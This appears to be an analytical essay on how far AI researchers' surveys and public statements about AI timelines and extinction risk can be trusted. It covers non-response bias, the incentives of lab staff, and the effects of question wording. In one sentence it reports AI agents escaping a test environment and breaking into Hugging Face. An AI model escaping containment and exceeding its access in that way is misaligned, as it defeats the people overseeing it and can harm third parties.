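Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to respond after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

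Dietterich's complaint about assuming HLMI applies to the question behind the 58% figure, but not to the survey's three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, which didn't assume HLMI and produced medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. His refusal is harder to deal with, because a survey's results would be biased toward people who accept its premise if those who reject it don't answer.

Other non-respondents did not object to the questions. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Some critics did take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it because he thought it emphasised baseless speculation about extinction.

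Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that refusals like Dietterich's can't have had much effect. Most people didn't know from the invitation that the survey would ask about extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, only 492 left without answering anything, and they could see at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. Almost everyone who started answering finished. Grace reasons that if the extinction questions put many people off, more would have quit on reaching them.

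The argument from completion is the weakest of these. Someone halfway through a 16-minute questionnaire that pays $50 has a good reason to finish, even if the questions are annoying. The 492 also matter more than the FAQ implies. In the worst case, where every one of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving 5% or more among people who opened the survey would drop from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall below 5%. But only about 30 of the 492 would need to have given 5% or more to keep the share above half, and some of the 492 were surely just busy.

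Most non-respondents, about 15,000 people, never opened the survey, so its questions could have put them off only if they recognised it from the email. Some probably did, because the invitation linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers, and those rounds had received a lot of press coverage. Others may distrust AI Impacts because it has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

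Suppose some non-respondents refused because of their opinions and would all have given less than 5%, while the rest resemble the respondents. The refusers would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents, or 2,500 people, to bring the median below 5%. Grace mentions a "tiny informal poll" that suggested a share of 10%, which she considers unlikely. At 10%, about 53% of all the authors would still give at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. However, a tiny poll can't reliably distinguish 10% from 16%.

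### Did worried researchers reply more often?

Conversely, the survey may have attracted people who already cared about extinction. Grace thinks AI safety researchers probably replied more often than others, and a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But there is fairly strong evidence that this didn't produce the 5% median.

Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if every one of them gave at least 5% for extremely bad outcomes, 53% of the remaining respondents would have done so too. AI Impacts found that people who had thought about these impacts only "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents as a whole.

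This check rules out enthusiasts as the source of the number, but it can't detect whether sceptics declined to take part, because they would be missing from every subgroup, including the one that had thought little about the subject.

An older survey gives some reason to think that sceptics tend not to reply. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two of the same conferences about the same range of outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They got replies from 524 of 2,652 people (20%), with a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes, as Grace and colleagues report. The response rate was higher and the median lower than in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, as one would expect if more sceptics had replied. But AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a higher response rate than the 2023 one, and its median was still 5%.

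The drop from 5% to 2% may not reflect a large difference in opinion. People favour round numbers when they estimate small probabilities, so if a modest share of a group moves from one side of 5% to the other, the median can jump to the next popular answer.

The median among all the authors on AI Impacts' mailing list in 2023 was more likely than not 5%, but 2% or 3% wouldn't be surprising. Anyone who quotes the 5% as the opinion of "AI researchers" should at least add that 85% of those invited didn't answer.

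AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the newer results might have helped. In a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote on 30 July 2025 that the results should be out soon. They don't appear to have been published since. The journal version of the 2023 results, which came out in October 2025, covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

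### People who volunteer a forecast

Public statements have no mailing list or response rate, because the speakers decide for themselves to speak. Someone who expects AGI eventually, but has no idea when, has less to announce than someone who expects it in three years, and may never mention it.

Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews allows a small comparison of public and private answers. He published two of the 18 dates he collected with names, 2029 and 2200, and kept the other 16 anonymous. A reader who saw only the named dates would have learned nothing about the rest. Eighteen people are too few to show that those with unusual views are generally more willing to go on the record, but if they were, a collection of public forecasts would be misleading.

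Published forecasts don't always give earlier dates than surveys do. Grace and colleagues list two by people they describe as AI safety experts. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky gave a median date of 2060, the same year that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI in 2022. Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2040 in 2022. The comparison is rough because some of the forecasts on their list are about AI that transforms the economy, which need not be able to do every human task.

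A survey organiser can at least count the people who didn't answer and look some of them up. Nobody can do this for AI builders who have never published a forecast, and collecting more public statements doesn't help, because those also come from people who chose to make them.

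## How employment, money and reputation affect what builders say

Most AI builders who speak in public stand to gain or lose by what they say. A chief executive who predicts human-level AI within three years gives people a reason to invest now. The same executive may have reason to sound calm to customers. These interests change how much a listener can learn from a statement, though they don't make it false.

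### Interests by role

| Role | What the person stands to gain or lose | Likely push on stated timelines | Likely push on stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Investment, sales, recruits, influence over regulation | Earlier | Higher when seeking rules or trust, lower when reassuring customers |
| Safety researcher | Resources for safety work, relations with the employer | Earlier, because urgent problems attract resources | Higher for the sake of the field, lower if a warning embarrasses the employer |
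| Capabilities researcher (someone who makes models more powerful) | Company shares, pride in the work | Earlier | Lower, because a high figure makes the job hard to justify |
| Former employee | Remaining shares, the need to justify leaving | Earlier after a resignation over safety | Higher after such a resignation, lower if the shares are valuable |
| Academic | Grants, standing among colleagues | Later where colleagues mock talk of AGI | Lower for the same reason, higher where safety grants are plentiful |
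| Campaigner | Donations, attention | Earlier if the cause is extinction, later if it is present-day harm | Higher or lower, again depending on the cause |

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has greatly changed what he says publicly about AI, according to statements collected by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In 2015 he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for federal licensing of AI, but by 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and writing that the transition would feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI became far more valuable over those ten years, so he had more to lose from regulation. That may explain the shift, or he may have changed his mind, and his statements alone aren't enough to tell which.

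Altman then moved back towards caution. After OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Money alone explains this shift less well than the previous one, though he was also answering for an embarrassing security failure.

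### How much a statement should change a listener's mind

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an executive sincerely believes AI could cause human extinction, and the executive then says in an interview that it could. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the executive would say this if they believed it, divided by the chance that they would say it if they didn't.

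In the first case, warnings are good publicity. An executive who believed in the danger would mention it 80% of the time, and one who didn't would still mention it 60% of the time. The chance that the executive is sincere becomes:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%

In the second case, the warning is expensive enough that a non-believer would give it only 10% of the time:

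(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

The same statement raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 13% in one case and to 47% in the other. A heavy penalty for speaking would deter many believers too, but this needn't weaken the evidence. If only 20% of believers and 2.5% of non-believers would speak, the ratio is still eight to one and the estimate still rises to 47%.

The 10% starting point is deliberately low. For someone who has spent years researching how AI might escape human control, 70% would be more reasonable, and would lead to 76% and 95% in the two cases. Much of the disagreement about whether builders "really mean it" is therefore about which starting point to use.

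A second speaker's statement adds almost nothing if both speakers are following the same publicity plan. If the two statements were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of eight, the ratios would multiply to 64 and raise the listener's probability from 10% to 88%.

Even a sincere belief can be wrong. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a high risk of extinction. Safety-minded companies attract worried people, so perhaps 60% of their staff would believe the risk is high if it were, and 40% would believe this even if it weren't. Learning that one employee sincerely believes the risk is high then raises the listener's estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

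Staff know some things that outsiders don't. Axios argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but concedes that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise". Early access helps most with judging what the next model can do, and much less with judging whether a system that nobody has built would kill everyone.

### The warnings of September 2026

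Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, which helped make the models more capable.

Nolan reported that Coxon found different faults at the two companies. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions. He also insisted that the builders' fear of killing everyone by the end of the decade was "not a marketing stunt".

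Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon within hours. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his estimate of more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause extinction, perhaps in the next few years. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

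Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is the most testable claim any of them made, and it is about other people's opinions. Marks was well placed to hear those opinions, but he may have heard more from colleagues who agreed with him. Axios had independently found the dozens of insiders it spoke to "increasingly spooked", though a reporter's contacts aren't a random sample of staff either.

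Outside experts soon joined in. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This added little, since he had been giving figures of 10% to 20% for years. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to advance gradually and become safe, but he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People usually lose some reputation when they abandon a position they are known for, which makes his statement more informative. However, he made it while taking up a safety role at OpenAI, and a large danger is a good justification for accepting such a job.

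Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg counted 6.1 million views for a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026. He attributes the difference partly to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also points to the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the claim.

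### What the speakers gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but staff must stay for six before their shares vest (become theirs to keep), according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios contrasts Coxon with people who had resigned over safety earlier, after years at their companies, and had presumably kept their stock.

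The timing is informative because someone who was merely bored or had found a better job would probably have waited the two months. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Leike, by contrast, went on to work at Anthropic, so a public resignation over safety doesn't have to end a career in AI.

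Coxon did keep his shares in OpenAI. If alarm raises the value of every leading AI company, as the marketing theory holds, he could still profit from it. But he had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility, which seems unlikely to help its share price. His sacrifice is strong evidence that he meant what he said. It is weaker evidence about conditions inside Anthropic, because he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that competitive pressure would make it do so later.

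Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing as definite. They kept their jobs at a company whose chief executive talks openly about catastrophe, and a warning is safer there than at most companies. Many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

The marketing theory explains some parts of his post better than others. The claim that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI is extremely powerful, which might help sell it. But the admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence makes neither the product nor the management look good. A marketing department would be unlikely to write that weeks before a share sale, so the admission deserves a much higher likelihood ratio than the headline figure.

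A sentence about extinction in an AI company's share prospectus would show little about what its directors believe. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI would have to list their risks, possibly including existential ones, in the prospectuses they file with the US securities regulator before going public. Companies can be sued over misleading prospectuses, so a statement there is more serious than a post on X. But the legal danger comes mostly from leaving a risk out, and lawyers therefore routinely list remote risks. A detailed account of how extinction might come about, and what the company would give up to avoid it, would show more about the directors' beliefs.

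### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI outrunning people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such work.

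The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on 28 July, the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Willison (2026) reported that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

Nearly half the signatories came from Anthropic, although Google employs far more people. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also signed, as did several co-founders. Coxon and Hubinger signed too. Signing may have been harder for employees of Meta, whose leaders have rarely discussed extreme risks in public, but its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was among the most prominent signatories.

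Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the text did not call on any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. A person who thought a catastrophe very unlikely could still sign, because they might want that option as a precaution.

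The comments left by some of the 1,134 signatories show this range, which readers could not learn from the total alone. One Anthropic employee did not believe the pace was dangerous yet. A research scientist at Google feared that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. One person at OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" and said they firmly opposed regulatory capture. A Meta engineer expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and thought the means of controlling it would not be ready.

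The anonymous signatures have an advantage as evidence because the people behind them had little reason to pretend. They risked little at work, but they also gained no credit with colleagues or the public. Nearly a quarter of signatories withheld their names, which also suggests that some staff saw a risk in being named, even when their own executives had signed.

The list is still a petition, so it doesn't count employees who read the statement and declined to sign. The signatories also include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. The list is good evidence that concern about automated AI research is common enough in these companies to produce more than a thousand signatures in a few days, but it can't show what share of their researchers are concerned.

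### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) explains that large AI companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle. A company could therefore talk up the danger to win rules that hurt its smaller rivals.

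David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 he said it had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. In August 2026 Sacks said Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

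Amodei later set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

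The charge best fits certification and inspection, which are easier for a company worth $2 trillion than for a new rival approaching the frontier. But the plan is aimed at frontier companies, so most start-ups would fall outside it, and the waiting period would hold back whichever company had the strongest model, which would often be Anthropic. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to propose delaying itself, unless it expected the delay to hurt them more.

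The conduct of Google and Meta is also evidence against the idea that talk of extinction is simply good business. Both companies had plenty of lawyers and stood to benefit from rules that burden start-ups, yet their leaders played down the danger. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic could still profit from a reputation for caution that Google and Meta weren't seeking.

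Even if Sacks were right about Amodei's motives, his criticism would apply less to Coxon, who had no Anthropic shares left to protect. Amodei's motives also would not settle how dangerous AI is, because a company can lobby for a rule that benefits it and still be right that the rule is needed.

### Putting the same question to insiders and outsiders

A fairer test of whether employment affects opinions is to ask people inside and outside industry the same question in private. AI Impacts' 2023 survey did this, and both groups gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Respondents knew that their names would not be published beside their answers, so they could not use those answers to impress investors or regulators. If working in industry strongly raised or lowered people's private estimates, the two medians should have differed.

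The test is crude. "Industry" covers anyone who works at a company, including many who have never trained a frontier model, and respondents' preference for round numbers could hide a modest difference. The test also concerns harm, while the clearest incentive to exaggerate is about timelines. The LEAP panel partly covers timelines. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that computer scientists, economists, and professionals in industry and policy did not differ systematically on the panel's questions about AI progress. Those groups mix disciplines and employers, so this is only a rough comparison between insiders and outsiders.

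AI companies have also polled their own staff. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report that accompanied the model in November 2025), Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. They estimated that the model had raised their productivity by a median of 100% and a mean of 220%. None thought it had crossed the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace such a researcher after three months of better tooling, and none thought it could.

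Anthropic chose the participants, asked the questions and published the results. Heavy users are well placed to judge what a model can do, but they are also likely to find it most useful, so the 100% figure is a poor guide to the average employee. A high productivity figure is good for sales, while crossing the threshold would have triggered further safety requirements. Both answers suit the company, though they may also be correct.

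These polls can't test Marks's claim about senior staff and extinction because they are too small and cover what current models can do. An outside organisation could test it by inviting every employee of several companies to take a survey, hiding individual answers from employers, and publishing the results by seniority along with the response rate.

### Who pays for the surveys

Survey organisers have interests too. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded both the AI Impacts survey and the 2023 adversarial collaboration. It has spent heavily on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The objection is that organisers who depend on such a funder may, perhaps without noticing, adjust their questions or methods in ways that produce alarming answers.

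In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace responds to the concern that funders might bias its survey. She says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any one funder. She adds that much of the survey's money went to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and she thinks it would be strange to pay $100,000 to reduce bias and then become obliged to a funder to reintroduce it.

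These replies are fairly convincing against deliberate distortion, but they don't address how a funder can influence a field without asking anyone to change an answer. A funder can choose teams that already think extinction is worth asking about, and those teams then write the questions. Money may have been easy to find because many funders care about the subject. Attention is another incentive. Grace notes that the first survey, from 2016, led to the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and a survey that found no cause for concern would probably have attracted less interest.

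Readers can check some of this, because AI Impacts publishes its questions, its response rate and the answers to several versions of the extinction question. They can also check whether funded projects produce results that would disappoint the funder. For example, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views, which is not the result an organisation worried about AI would have wanted.

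## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Even a researcher with nothing to gain can give very different answers to nearly the same question, depending on the wording. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or answer format when the subject stays the same. Grace and colleagues looked for framing effects by writing several versions of their main questions and randomly assigning respondents to them. Random groups of several hundred people should hold nearly the same views on average, so a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the questions. Comparing two separate surveys can't isolate the effect of wording or format, because the people and the dates differ too.

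### Naming a year or naming a probability

After reading the definition of HLMI, half of the respondents in 2023 entered the number of years until it would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half entered the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers in either format.

The 875 people who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, in 2040, while the 837 who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The two groups therefore gave opposite answers on whether HLMI was more likely than not within 20 years.

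Grace and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in their earlier surveys, so this one is unlikely to be a fluke. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to reach their published date of 2047. Using only one format with the same researchers would have given a date of 2040 or 2057.

The numbers printed in the question may be part of the cause. Someone who sees "40 years" may take it as a hint that the wait could reasonably be that long, and an empty box gives no such hint. People may also hesitate to give a high probability to something so drastic, and those who named years never had to choose a probability. A version that asked about 5, 10 and 15 years would help separate these explanations. The expected date should move earlier if the printed numbers act as hints, and stay late if people are reluctant to enter high probabilities.

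Wording distorts comparisons over time much less, provided that it stays the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years, which combined both formats. The claim that researchers moved their dates earlier is therefore safer than the claim that they expect HLMI in 2047.

Keeping the wording fixed can also preserve mistakes. Respondents who were asked for probabilities saw 10, 20 and 50 years for most other milestones, but 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The 40 was a slip in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that their results would stay comparable.

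### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. HLMI covers every *task*, while FAOL requires machines that can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

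The 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the 774 who answered about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. The gap was 69 years, down from 104 in 2022.

The forecasts for single jobs were inconsistent with the forecast for HLMI. The expected dates for automating the work of a surgeon and of an AI researcher were both later than the one for HLMI, which by definition covers everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. Different people answered the questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But a group can't coherently expect machines to master every task before they master the tasks of one profession.

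Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they list several candidates:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".
- The FAOL respondents first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated.
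- Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may have thought FAOL meant that employers would actually have replaced their workers, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

The assumption about disruption probably can't explain the 69-year gap alone, since respondents would have to expect disasters that set science back by decades. Naming a hard job looks more important. Someone who has just thought of a job that machines will struggle with can't sensibly give an earlier date for *all* jobs than for that one, while someone answering about "every task" may have typical office work in mind. The most common type of job named was computer and mathematical work, so many respondents may have thought their own line of work would hold out longest. But naming a hard job can't fully explain the gap either,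 because respondents gave their dates for surgeons and AI researchers before they had to name a last job. The word "occupation" may also push dates later. A survey could easily test the effect of naming a hard job by having a random group name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date for HLMI.

A third way of estimating the date gave a result much closer to the HLMI answer. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the progress needed for human-level performance the area had made in that time. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because a projection for one area, such as speech recognition, doesn't cover all human work. For now, anyone who quotes the HLMI date of 2047 as the researchers' forecast should also quote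 the FAOL date of 2116.

A few words in the description of a task can matter. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that, by about 2050, AI could solve a famous open problem in mathematics "without more input from humans". In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of such problems. A proof that a mathematician and an AI model found together would satisfy the 2025 question but not the 2023 one. But the experts also answered two years later, and nobody randomised the wording, so the wording is only one possible reason for the earlier date.

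### Three versions of the extinction question

Each respondent to the 2023 survey saw one of three questions about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the deadline.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
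| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. People could also use AI that works well to build a terrible weapon. The probability for loss of control should therefore be no higher than the probability for AI advances in general, but the median was twice as high and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. A difference in means that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern in smaller groups (15.7% for AI advances in general and 20.5% for loss of control). A likely reason is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture, and people tend to judge what they can picture as more probable.

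The deadline made little difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean was lower by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps most respondents thought any such disaster would come within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the deadline.

Almost everyone also answered the broader question about HLMI, in which they divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues find it reassuring that the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%. The means were further apart, at 9% for the broader question and 14% to 19% for the three direct ones. One would expect the broader question to get the higher figure, because it assumed that HLMI would exist and because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. But people probably find it harder to give 60% to the worst outcome when they have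 to divide 100% among five. The format seems to have reduced the number of very high answers without changing the median, which is a good reason to rely on the median here.

None of the four questions is about literal extinction alone. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace counts this as one of the survey's main limitations. Some respondents wrote in worries about other outcomes, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about those than about everyone dying. Reporting the 5% in a headline as "the risk of human extinction" therefore overstates what the respondents said.

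Some changes of wording make little difference. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were almost the same, even though the extra example might have appealed to people who care about bias and not about extinction.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

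The largest framing effect of all comes from the report on the 2022 forecasting tournament. Its organisers also put questions to college graduates, who were members of the public and not forecasters or experts. One group estimated the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage, and its median answer was 5%. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Its median was about 1 in 15 million. The ratio between the two answers is:

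0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

By comparison, the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of only a little more than 150.

The organisers changed the examples and the format at the same time, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much each contributed to the effect. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suspected that a series of very unlikely examples would have a stronger effect than the format. Another expected the effect to survive with hardly any examples, because people mostly see "1 in X" odds in settings such as lotteries, where the chances are tiny. Asking for a percentage also influences answers, by drawing people towards numbers between 1 and 99. The experiment therefore gives as much reason to be cautious about the 5% as about the 1 in 15 million.

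If AI researchers are equally suggestible, the survey's 5% is nearly worthless. Grace thinks this unlikely and gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ:

- Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more. If 5% really stands for something minuscule, it is unclear what the answers of 10% and 50% stand for.
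- As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and even if it is real, the answers in the "1 in X" format may be the less reliable ones.
- People who think about AI risk for a long time presumably come across other rare events to compare it with. If such comparisons drastically lowered estimates, these people should give lower numbers, but they give similar or higher ones.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. College graduates answered 5% on one form, while similar people answered 1 in 15 million on another. The most natural explanation is that they had no number in mind and made one up to suit the form. Rounding explains little of the difference. The last reason is better, though people who are already worried also spend more time on the subject, which could hide a real effect of comparisons. Grace is surely right that researchers who work with probabilities every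 day should be harder to sway than the general public. But even a thousandth of the effect on the college graduates, a factor of 750, would reduce 5% to less than 0.01%.

An experiment on AI researchers could settle much of this. The organisers would randomly assign them to four groups, which would answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without seeing examples of rare events. A fifth group could see examples ranging from very unlikely to very likely, to test whether the choice of examples matters. Each group would also estimate some risks with known frequencies, such as dying in a plane crash, to show which format produces more accurate answers. Finally, each person would see their answer in everyday terms and could change it. For example, a 5% chance is roughly the chance of rolling an 11 with two dice, and 1 in 15 million is roughly the chance of correctly calling 24 coin tosses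 in a row.

### Asking what worries researchers most

All the questions so far mention the event and ask for its date or probability. The University College London survey, whose results O'Donovan and colleagues published, included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam concludes that researchers' concerns are far more immediate than the headlines about extinction suggest.

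This 3.4% and the AI Impacts median of 5% could both be correct, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Suppose 1,000 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread misinformation. They could all reasonably name misinformation as their greatest worry. Their answers to the open question would then show 0% worrying most about extinction, and their answers to the closed question would have a median of 5%, with no change in anyone's opinion.

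The AI Impacts survey, which produced the 5% figure, also contains evidence that real researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents a list of 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. An everyday harm, false information, came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

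Each of the 11 scenarios, including that catastrophe, was nevertheless of at least substantial concern to more than 30% of respondents. This is about ten times the share who named existential risk when asked the open question. A list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of and lets them express concern about several at once. An open question shows what is already on their minds but misses their second and third worries.

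The labels also affect the result. Karanam did most of the sorting by hand, using 50 labels, and a concern looks smaller when it is spread across several of them. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate from existential risk, and the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went under "safety". Adding alignment and disempowerment to existential risk would raise its share to at most 8.4%, since some answers may have had more than one of these labels. Malicious use would still come first, but by a small margin.

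The survey's 4% response rate is a more serious problem. Worried researchers may have been more or less likely than others to reply, so the 3.4% could be too high or too low. The answers to the open question are good evidence that extinction was not the main worry of most researchers who took part, but they can't show how likely those researchers thought extinction was.

### Predicting a vote or predicting the future

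Even a good question can mislead readers if its answer is reported as the answer to a different question. Panelists for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the report, in November 2025, presented that figure as the chance of rapid progress.

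A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a party that expects 23% of the vote doesn't have a 23% chance of winning. Two panelists could both answer 23% while giving rapid progress very different probabilities. One is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. The other gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the outcome will be so obvious that everyone will vote for rapid progress if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't.

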